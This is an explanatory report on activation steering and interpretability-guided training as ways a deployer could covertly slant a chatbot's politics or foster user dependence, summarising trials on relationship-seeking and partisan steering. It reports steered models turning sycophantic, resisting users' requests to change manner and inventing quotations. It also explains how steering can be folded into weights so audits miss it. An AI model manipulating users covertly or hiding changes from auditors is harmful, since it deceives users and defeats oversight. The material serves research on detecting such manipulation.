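# Representation steering and interpretability as tools for shaping users' beliefs

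## How a chatbot's leanings can be set, and what counts as shaping beliefs

Representation steering, or activation steering, changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its input text. It grew out of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers have used it to make chatbots more or less flattering, more or less likely to refuse requests, and warmer or colder towards users.

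A deployer (whoever runs the chatbot) could in principle use the same method to slant what the chatbot tells people about politics, or to make the chatbot harder to stop using. Users would see only ordinary replies. How worrying this is depends on how the method works, what else a deployer can adjust, and where the line falls between informing people and manipulating them.

### Adding a direction to a model's activations

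A language model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

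Since every layer works by adding to the stream, an engineer can add something too. Write h for the activations at one layer. Steering replaces them with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a direction that corresponds to some trait or topic, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The user's words and the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) stay as they were.

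To compute the vector v, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. They ran each question through Meta's Llama 2 twice, once ending with each answer's letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. They then subtracted the opposite answer's activations from the trait answer's and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to get v. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions of a question share, which in theory leaves only the trait. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

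The researchers also wrote open-ended questions to test for sycophancy, including one that proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Adding the sycophancy vector at a strength of 2 led the model to call this a great idea, while subtracting the vector led it to mention sugar and calories. Results varied a good deal by trait. On multiple-choice tests of a larger Llama 2, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of its matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

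Suppose, as an invented example, that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model's score for A is higher by 0.2. The chance of A is then 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%. If a steering vector adds 0.8 to the gap, making it 1.0, the chance of A for the same prompt rises to 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%.

Statisticians call the gap in this example the log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering acts on real models in much this way, by adding a constant to the log-odds of a behaviour whatever the input. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things typical of, for instance, a narcissist, and varied the steering strength and the number of example exchanges in the prompt. Their formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on held-out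 data.

A fixed push has the most effect when the model is nearly undecided. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 55% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Because the effects of prompt and steering add up, a weak steering vector may do almost nothing in most conversations, yet change the answer in one where the user's own words had already brought the model close to switching.

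Steering can change a model's behaviour only to a limited extent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two models at increasing steering strengths. The log-odds of the target trait rose linearly at first, then levelled off. Text quality was best near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction, with replies becoming incoherent or ignoring the request. A deployer who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has to keep the strength within the range where the prose still reads normally. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

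A shift from B to A can also reflect a preference for the letter rather than for the answer's meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors again. Under the original lettering, the vectors moved the score towards the intended answer by 4.63. Under one of the new letterings, they still pushed towards the old letter by 3.07, but away from the intended meaning by 0.97, so they had mostly encoded the letter. On a different set of social judgements, the vectors mainly followed the meaning. Because the result varies, steering needs to be checked on free-form answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

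### Four places where a deployer can intervene

Most deployers start with the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's conversation. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), companies use it to set roles and personas, impose guardrails and specify formats, and they can rewrite it on short notice. Most providers of large models keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct the model to refuse if a user asks to see them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that some companies publish theirs, sometimes after public pressure.

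The company that builds a model writes one layer of instructions, and a deployer or outside developer adds another. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) points out that each can do so without seeing what the others wrote. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) describes system prompts that people have extracted from running products, with passages on identity, values and communication style. It also warns that a model does not always act on the position stated in its prompt, so reading the prompt does not replace testing the answers.

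Steering a model's activations requires control of the machine that runs the model. The steering doesn't appear in the conversation or the system prompt, so a user could read every word that went into the model and find no sign of it. Only the staff who run the model, or an auditor with the same access, can check for it. Users' own instructions are also less likely to override steering than prompting, which is partly why Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) chose steering for their experiments in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

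Many chatbots also offer persona settings, a menu from which the user picks "friendly" or "formal". This is the most open of the four because the user knows that a setting exists and which one is on. But the user can tell little from the label about how the setting works. A chatbot might use a paragraph of hidden instructions, a persona vector (a steering vector for a character trait) or a separately trained model to make itself "friendly", and any of these could change more than the tone.

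The remaining option is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. Users cannot see it. Someone who has the weights from before and after can tell that they differ, but not what the change does, just by comparing billions of numbers.

Steering can be equivalent to changing a model's stored parameters, which is what fine-tuning does. Each linear step in a model computes Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a grid of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. Xu and colleagues show that adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the result is the same as replacing b with b + αv. A company could therefore write the vector permanently into the model file, and an auditor searching the running software for a steering step would find none.

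### Training with the help of interpretability

In ordinary fine-tuning, the company rewards responses it likes, and the model picks up whatever those responses have in common, whether or not the company intended it. In interpretability-guided fine-tuning, the company uses measurements of the model's activations to choose the training data or the training target, or to correct the model during training.

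Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out how to do this. They first use interpretability tools to find the concepts that separate the responses raters preferred from those they rejected. If one of those concepts is unwelcome, say flattery, a developer has several ways to keep the model from learning it:

- Remove or play down the training examples that carry it.
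- Put an instruction to flatter into the prompt during training and take it out afterwards, so that the model ties the flattery to the instruction.
- Steer the model towards flattery during training and stop afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait, so training has little reason to build it into the weights.
- Subtract a penalty from the reward: r′ = r − λs. Here r is the original reward, s is a score, read from the activations, for how flattering a response is, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

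The method can also strengthen a trait. Flipping the sign of the penalty gives the model extra reward for the trait, and steering against a trait during training makes the model learn it more strongly. Bhalla and colleagues used such amplification to strengthen a model's safeguards and to make one more playful. In a separate test, they found that rewriting 5% of the training examples to be, for example, cheerful or overconfident was enough to produce each trait in Llama-3.1-8B. These traits mostly concern tone, but the calculation is the same for any concept a company chooses to score, including a political one, provided the model represents it in a form the tools can read. After training, no hidden instruction or vector remains, only the new weights and the company's records.

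### Informing, persuading, manipulating

Whether a deployer wrongs users by making its chatbot favor certain views depends on the kind of influence involved. Informing someone means giving them facts relevant to their question without trying to lead them to a particular conclusion. Persuading someone, in the sense philosophers usually approve of, means offering reasons the person can think about and reject. Studies of chatbots use "persuasion" more loosely, so it helps to distinguish a persuasion attempt, in which the model argues for a view, from a persuasive effect, which is a measured change in what somebody believes.

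Manipulation is harder to define. Here it means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often because it is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) requires the influence to always be hidden. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is hidden when people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this view, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open, because its targets discover it only afterwards, if at all.

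Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that much manipulation is done openly. He borrows the example of a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. She can see exactly what he is doing. Hidden influence also isn't always manipulation, since a nurse assisting at an operation influences a patient who does not notice, and nobody would call that manipulation. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is distinguished by carelessness, in that manipulators do not care whether their method shows the other person any good reason to go along.

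A view between these positions fits chatbots rather well. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts of manipulation on which the influence can be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden. A chatbot user can read every sentence of the reply without being able to see that someone chose its slant, or why.

These accounts of manipulation classify some real cases differently. A chatbot could covertly favor one side just by selecting true and relevant facts that support it. Susser and colleagues' definition might not cover this, because the selection doesn't obviously exploit any weakness, although according to the encyclopedia, selection alone can sometimes manipulate. Klenk could still object to a chatbot that openly pleads with users not to log off. A rule that only required disclosure would deal better with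 the covert chatbot than with the pleading one.

The second chatbot illustrates a harm other than false or slanted belief. A chatbot could make users dependent on it without ever voicing an opinion. Kirk and colleagues rely on a distinction in psychology between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Dependence, in this sense, is a continuing or growing desire to use a chatbot without matching enjoyment or benefit.

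A company accused of any of this has an obvious defence, which is factually correct: no model is neutral to begin with. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a large study in which people rated the default answers of leading models. Every model except Grok won more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives. The leanings varied by issue, and Grok's changed sides depending on the topic. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, because full neutrality is impossible in principle when groups disagree about which answers are neutral and which are biased.

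The fact that some lean is unavoidable does not excuse installing one deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. An accidental lean left over from training data is like the ordinary bumping, while one that a company chooses, installs and does not disclose is closer to the shove, even if the two would look identical in a transcript.

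### What a covert tilt has to achieve

To shape what people believe, a hidden slant must change the chatbot's answers, influence the people who read them, and go unnoticed. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others.

The amount of manipulative language in a chatbot's answers is not a reliable measure of how much they change users' beliefs. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants and found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far participants' beliefs or choices moved. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with a chatbot that in some cases had a hidden aim. They applied existing tools for detecting manipulation to the conversations.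 One tool's rating of persuasiveness had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the belief change, and its check for whether the chatbot had used any persuasion tactic had almost no correlation with it. Auditors who search transcripts for suspicious language could therefore miss conversations that changed users' beliefs.

The toy example also shows why steering is hard to notice. If a hundred people ask the question, steering gives about 18 more of them answer A. If one in ten of those 18 came to believe it, a rate chosen purely for illustration, that would be fewer than two people in a hundred, but 18,000 in a million. No single user has grounds for suspicion, because 55 in every hundred would have received A without steering.

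A tester comparing the chatbot before and after the change would need roughly 110 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. This assumes the tester had collected answers to the right question before the change.

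## The four-week trial of a chatbot steered to seek a relationship

Research on steering usually measures only the model's answers. Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), also measured how a steered chatbot affected its users. In spring 2025, about 2,000 British adults talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Its manner varied by group, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship.

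In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) explained that automated tests of a model's replies cannot measure such effects, which also depend on the user, the setting and the length of the interaction.

### How the researchers built and checked the vector

The researchers defined "relationship-seeking" as using humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and building a bond, such as by gradually disclosing more and showing an investment in the user. They had three language models write test conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. After discarding poor examples and splitting up the longer conversations, they had 16,141 pairs of replies.

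Panickssery and colleagues had computed their steering vectors by averaging differences in activations. Kirk and colleagues instead trained a vector, adjusting its numbers step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(dβ(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ measures how much the vector raises the probability of the relationship-seeking reply. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the steered probability to the unsteered one. R₂ is the same measure for the relationship-avoiding reply. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. At each step, d is randomly +1 or −1. When it is +1, the researchers add the vector, and the loss falls as the relationship-seeking reply becomes more likely relative to the relationship-avoiding one. When it is −1, they subtract the vector, and the loss falls as the relationship-avoiding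 reply becomes relatively more likely. This trains a single vector that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added and less so when subtracted.

The researchers applied the steering at layer 31 of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. In a calibration study, 297 people rated and ranked conversations at different steering strengths. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with strength, and the replies stayed about equally coherent between −1 and +1, so the researchers used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the main trials.

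The researchers could also have made the chatbot warm with a system prompt, but they wanted finer control over how warm it was. Another model scored replies for relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. One unit of steering raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in the wording of a prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, since Llama was steered and the other two were prompted.

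To check that participants could not undo the treatment, the researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot, midway through a conversation, to act more like a tool or more like a close friend. With steering at −1.5 or +1.5, these requests moved the score by less than 0.25 points. With prompting, a request for less warmth lowered it by 3.9 to 4.5 points, nearly erasing the persona. The test used stronger steering than any participant in the main trials encountered, so users may be able to override the milder settings more easily. But a deployer using strong steering could leave users unable to reduce the warmth by asking.

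The vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Its scores on a standard test of general knowledge stayed between 80.2% and 82.0% at strengths from −1 to +1. A company could therefore make its model friendlier, also make it more sycophantic, and see nothing unusual in its ordinary performance tests.

### What participants did and what they knew

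The repeated-exposure trial began with 2,028 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five steering strengths, to either personal and emotional topics or debates on UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants rated the chatbot after each one and answered longer questions about attachment every Friday.

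A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with the chatbot. About a month later, 1,303 of them returned to answer questions on wellbeing, AI consciousness and their future plans. This group was meant to help separate effects that build up over weeks from those of a single session.

All participants gave informed consent. At the end of each week, they received links to health information or balanced news coverage. After the trial, they received a long debrief about the research aims, relationships between people and AI, and opinions about AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues do not report whether anyone told participants that the researchers had altered the model's activations, or in which direction, though the debrief may have covered this. The trial did not compare people who knew about the steering with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether disclosure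 would have weakened the effects.

Each week, participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations. People with the warm versions gave ratings 8.93 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect appeared even when the chatbot had no memory, so users can evidently notice that a chatbot is attentive and still be wrong about why.

### Liking and wanting

The main comparisons pool the two positive strengths against the two negative ones. All the figures below are on scales from 0 to 100.

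| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How engaging it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Reliance: acting on its advice, wishing to consult it between sessions | +2.71 |
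| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or can feel | +4.93 |

The warm chatbot became less appealing over the four weeks. After the first conversation, people found it about 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth its lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbot fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold one rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the cold chatbot.

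Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the groups, and by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit of steering strength. That extra growth adds up to a difference of less than 2 points between a chatbot at −0.5 and one at +0.5 from the first Friday to the last. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be sadness at losing it rather than attachment that had been growing all month.

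Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that fading excitement and deepening attachment can be healthy, as in a long friendship. They argue this case was different because participants didn't get the rewards of a deepening relationship. Feelings of understanding and connection fell by 1.70 points a week across all the groups, and faster with warmer steering.

Compared with the cold chatbot, a month with the warm one had no detectable effect on emotional health (−0.02 standard deviations) or social health (+0.05). The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.10 to +0.06, so a sizeable benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely for the average participant. The warm chatbot slightly improved people's mood right after they talked to it, by 2.89 points, but this effect also shrank over the month.

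The topic of conversation made more difference. People who spent the month discussing personal and emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with the single-exposure group, the policy debaters had improved and the emotional group had not changed. The researchers concluded that the emotional group had missed a benefit, and that the emotional conversations had not directly harmed them.

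The last rows of the table bear most directly on whether steering can shape beliefs. The vector made the chatbot behave as if it had feelings and experiences, and after a month people were somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems in general have them, though most still doubted it. Repeated exposure to this change in manner shifted their opinion even though nobody had asked the model to argue that AI is conscious. In the single-exposure group, warm steering made no significant difference to this belief a month later, which suggests that one conversation is not enough for a lasting change.

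### Why the middle of the range had the largest effects

Likeability, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a strength of 0.5, not at 1. The researchers fitted curves of this form, where λ is the steering strength and y is the rating:

y = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For most of these ratings, b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative. With invented values of 8, −4 and −5, raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 changes the rating by 4 − 1 − 0.6, or about +2.4, but raising it from 0 to 1 changes the rating by 8 − 4 − 5, or −1. The squared and cubed terms are small at low strengths but grow faster than the linear term as the strength approaches 1.

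Kirk and colleagues suggest that the curve reflects something like the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. On this account, people like a little warmth but are put off by a chatbot that gushes and claims a life of its own. Incoherent replies are a less likely cause, since the calibration study found little loss of coherence in this range. The trial tested only five strengths, so the true peak could lie somewhat to either side of 0.5.

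The belief that AI really is conscious instead rose linearly with steering strength, up to the strongest setting. So the strength at which people like a chatbot most may not be the one that changes their beliefs most.

Chatbots on the market were already close to the peak. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on their scale. The median 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as Llama steered at about 0.27. From there, a company could increase attachment with only a modest change. Users like the resulting setting better than the extremes and have little reason to complain about it.

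### Number needed to harm, and what the dependence profile measures

Because averages can hide differences between people, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking (ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was) and one for wanting (separation distress). Both rose for 44.8% of participants and both fell for 19.1%. Another 12.7% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.4% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming.

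They then used a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to suffer the outcome. If p₁ is the share affected among those exposed and p₀ the share among those not exposed, the number is

NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

The researchers report an NNH of 20 for warm compared with cold steering, which is a difference of 1/20, or 5 percentage points. They also report an odds ratio of 1.32, so the odds of showing the profile were 1.32 times as high with the warm chatbot. The two figures are consistent if about 21% of people with the cold chatbot showed the profile. Their odds would be 0.21/0.79, or about 0.27. Multiplying by 1.32 gives about 0.35, which corresponds to 26% of people with the warm chatbot, or 5 points more.

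The number was 28 for emotional compared with political conversations. It was 12, or about 8 extra people in every hundred, for people who had both the warm chatbot and emotional topics compared with people who had the cold chatbot and politics. Small changes in the percentages change these numbers noticeably. A difference of 4.3 points instead of 5 would turn the 20 into 23, and 9.1 points instead of 8.3 would turn the 12 into 11. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and make it easier for such an effect to reach significance.

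"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, because the profile is based on the direction of two trends in people's ratings, not on whether they used the chatbot more than they intended, tried to stop and failed, or neglected sleep, work or friends. The wanting trend rests on four weekly answers to a single question about sadness. If coin tosses decided the direction of both trends, about 25% of people would still fit the profile, so the overall figure of 23.4% is very weak evidence on its own. The difference between the groups is more informative, because random assignment makes chance or personality an unlikely explanation for it. The combination of warmth and emotional topics also had a moderate effect, between 0.44 and 0.65 standard deviations, on how far wanting had diverged from liking.

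Wider research supports a cautious reading of the trial. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The trial offers some evidence of dependence as defined earlier, but does not show that anyone became unable to stop.

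### Weaknesses in the evidence

Nearly all of the outcomes are self-reports. To check them against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish immediately or say goodbye to the chatbot first. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 versus 35.9).

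But people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Steering strength did have an effect across all five settings, with the goodbye rate highest at moderate warmth and rising again at the coldest setting. Kirk and colleagues suspect that some people were curious how such a businesslike chatbot would respond to a goodbye. This is plausible, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye at the coldest setting felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Still, the only behavioural test only partly supports the questionnaire results.

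Participants were also paid to come back every weekday, so their attendance doesn't show that they wanted to. The trial measured how likely people thought they were to seek AI companionship, though Gausen summed it up by saying that people sought more of it even as they enjoyed it less. Gausen also spoke of self-reinforcing loops of attachment. The evidence for a loop is that people who felt more separation distress also expected to seek more AI companionship, but this correlation could arise because some people are more drawn to AI companions in general.

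Some comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are also less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People in the month-long trial said goodbye more often (43.9% against 28.0%), but those willing to commit to a month of daily conversations may have been more interested in chatbots from the start. The same problem affects the apparent gain in emotional health from a month of policy debates, but not the comparisons between steering strengths within each study.

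The choice of comparison also makes the effects look larger than those a typical company would produce. The figures compare a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one. The researchers left the unsteered model out of their main contrasts because participants could change its manner by asking. A company is unlikely to start with a cold chatbot, and moving an already friendly product up to 0.5 would presumably have smaller effects than those in the table.

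Religious participants, people from ethnic minorities and heavy users of AI were among the groups that scored higher on attachment, whichever version of the chatbot they had. Compared with people who rarely or never used AI, heavy users reported 11.4 points more separation distress and 19.9 points more desire for future companionship. None of 104 statistical tests showed that the combination of warm steering and emotional topics affected any group more than others.

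The results reported so far do not show whether the chatbot changed participants' political beliefs. In the policy debates, the chatbot was instructed to argue for each proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. The researchers also ran weekly tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving. They have reserved the results of the debates and these tasks for a separate paper. Other trials have tested political persuasion directly, and one of them, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that political views are harder to influence covertly.

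### Other trials of warm and flattering chatbots

The closest comparison is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers created the three versions with written instructions that varied only how the chatbot responded to people's opinions, keeping tone and style the same.

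People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. They are roughly 6% and 3% of the scale's range, close to the 2.71 to 6.04 points that Kirk and colleagues found for reliance, separation distress and future companionship. The comparison is rough because the scales and questions differ, but it suggests that a few sentences of instructions can have effects about as large as those of a trained steering vector.

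Flattery did not reduce the time people spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore describe a change in perception, in which friends and relatives seemed less satisfying by comparison. In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to. A deployer that simply followed its users' preferences would get much the same result as one that set out to create attachment.

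Ibrahim and colleagues' American participants felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, and this feeling rose faster when it flattered them, whereas feelings of understanding and connection fell in the British trial. The American participants answered straight after each conversation, which was always about personal matters, while the British participants looked back over a week, and half of them had been debating policy. Either difference might explain part of the gap. The claim that wanting grows while its rewards shrink depends partly on the fall in the British trial. Neither trial found that feeling understood by a chatbot led to wider benefits.

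Later papers describe the results of a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI differently, which makes its evidence harder to use. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent. That link could run in either direction, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more. By contrast, *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation influenced dependence.

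A smaller trial also found no social benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games, and the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial of that size has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so it can't rule out changes as small as those in the larger studies.

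Outside the laboratory, some users react much more strongly than these averages suggest. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports research finding that some people grieve when a company updates their AI companion's personality.

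## Finding and moving a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Kirk and colleagues steered a chatbot's warmth, and other researchers have steered political slant in much the same way, mostly in small models whose weights anyone can download. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Tam looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates Republican text from Democratic text, then pushed the activations along it as the model wrote.

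### Reading a politician's party from the activations

Tam used 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam showed the model one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the model's activations for every tweet at each of its 32 layers, and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) at each layer. The probe gives a tweet the score

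s = ω₁h₁ + ω₂h₂ + … + ω₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

where h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the activations at that layer. Training adjusts the numbers ω₁ to ω₄₀₉₆ until Republican tweets tend to score high and Democratic ones low. Together these numbers form a direction in activation space, so they can also serve as a steering vector.

Tam measured the probes by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC started at 0.53, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed high after that. At layer 18 it was 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets held back from training.

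The AUC of 0.945 measures how well the probe ranked tweets by party, not how often it classified them correctly. Many of the tweets have no partisan content, such as the "Happy Festivus" greeting that Senator Rand Paul posts every December. A model that must name a party can only guess at these, whereas the probe can give them a middling score, which is penalized less than a wrong guess. Tam's companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), gives the average and spread of the scores for each party. If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off at zero would put about 84% of tweets in the right party. The activations therefore held more information about party than the model's answers did, but the gap was probably nearer 20 percentage points than 30.

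Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had already found something similar in three older models with about 7 billion weights each. They prompted each model to write statements as 552 American politicians, and trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The probes read individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. The combined predictions from the best 32 heads ranked politicians the probes had not seen in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

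Because the prompts contained the politicians' names, the probes might have been picking up memorised facts about them. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets, and the predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. Tam avoided the problem by using only the text of tweets, but does not report testing the probe on politicians left out of training, so it may partly have learned the habits of individual authors. Together, the two studies are good evidence that these models represent American party politics in a form that a simple probe can detect.

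### How pushing the model changed its text

A model may hold information that it never uses in writing. To test whether the partisan direction affects the output, Tam intervened at layer 18, which leaves later layers room to act on the change. In some runs Tam pushed the activations towards the Republican or the Democratic side. In others Tam removed the direction:

h′ = h − (h·ω)ω

ω has length 1, so h·ω measures how far the activations h lie along it. Subtracting that amount of ω from h makes the score zero.

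The model completed 150 sentence openings on contested issues, and steering reversed some of its stances. On Medicare for All, it wrote of fair and comprehensive cover for every American when steered left and of a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. In other cases the tone changed more than the substance. For example, the model described Senator Bernie Sanders as either a champion of the working class or a member of the radical left.

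The model also invented quotations from real people. Even with the weakest steering Tam tried, its rightward answer on Medicare for All quoted a Republican congressman giving a specific figure for the tax increase. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything these people had said, although the model generally chose speakers whose politics matched the direction of the steering.

The pushes did not always work as intended. A rightward push on repealing Obamacare still produced an argument against repeal, now attributed to medical charities. A leftward push on enlarging the Supreme Court produced a warning against it, attributed to Barack Obama. Tam acknowledges in the companion paper that some pushes moved the text the wrong way. The study gives examples of each pattern but does not report how many of the 150 prompts showed it.

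Kim and colleagues tested steering by having their three models write 1,134 short statements on nine issues at different steering strengths. GPT-4o then rated each statement on a scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering moved the average answer in the intended direction, but individual answers remained hard to predict because steering strength accounted for only about 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 and 15% for the others (the squares of the correlations).

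Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues also found that it worked on a law and a strike that came after Llama 2's training data ended. The model could not have memorised either party's position on these, so it must have been applying a general slant.

### Why removing the direction did not make the answers neutral

With the partisan direction removed, the model completed the sentence about Sanders with a plain biography. But its output still included a conservative criticism of Medicare for All, that it is a step back for patient care, and a liberal criticism of repealing Obamacare, that it would lead to a public health crisis.

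Tam gives three possible explanations. The model may have a general leftward lean spread through its weights rather than along any one direction. Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the main one. Or later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from information stored elsewhere. A general leftward lean cannot explain the conservative answer on Medicare for All. The idea of several directions has some independent support from Hu, Yang and colleagues, who warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that analysing political opinions along a single axis can mix up different concepts.

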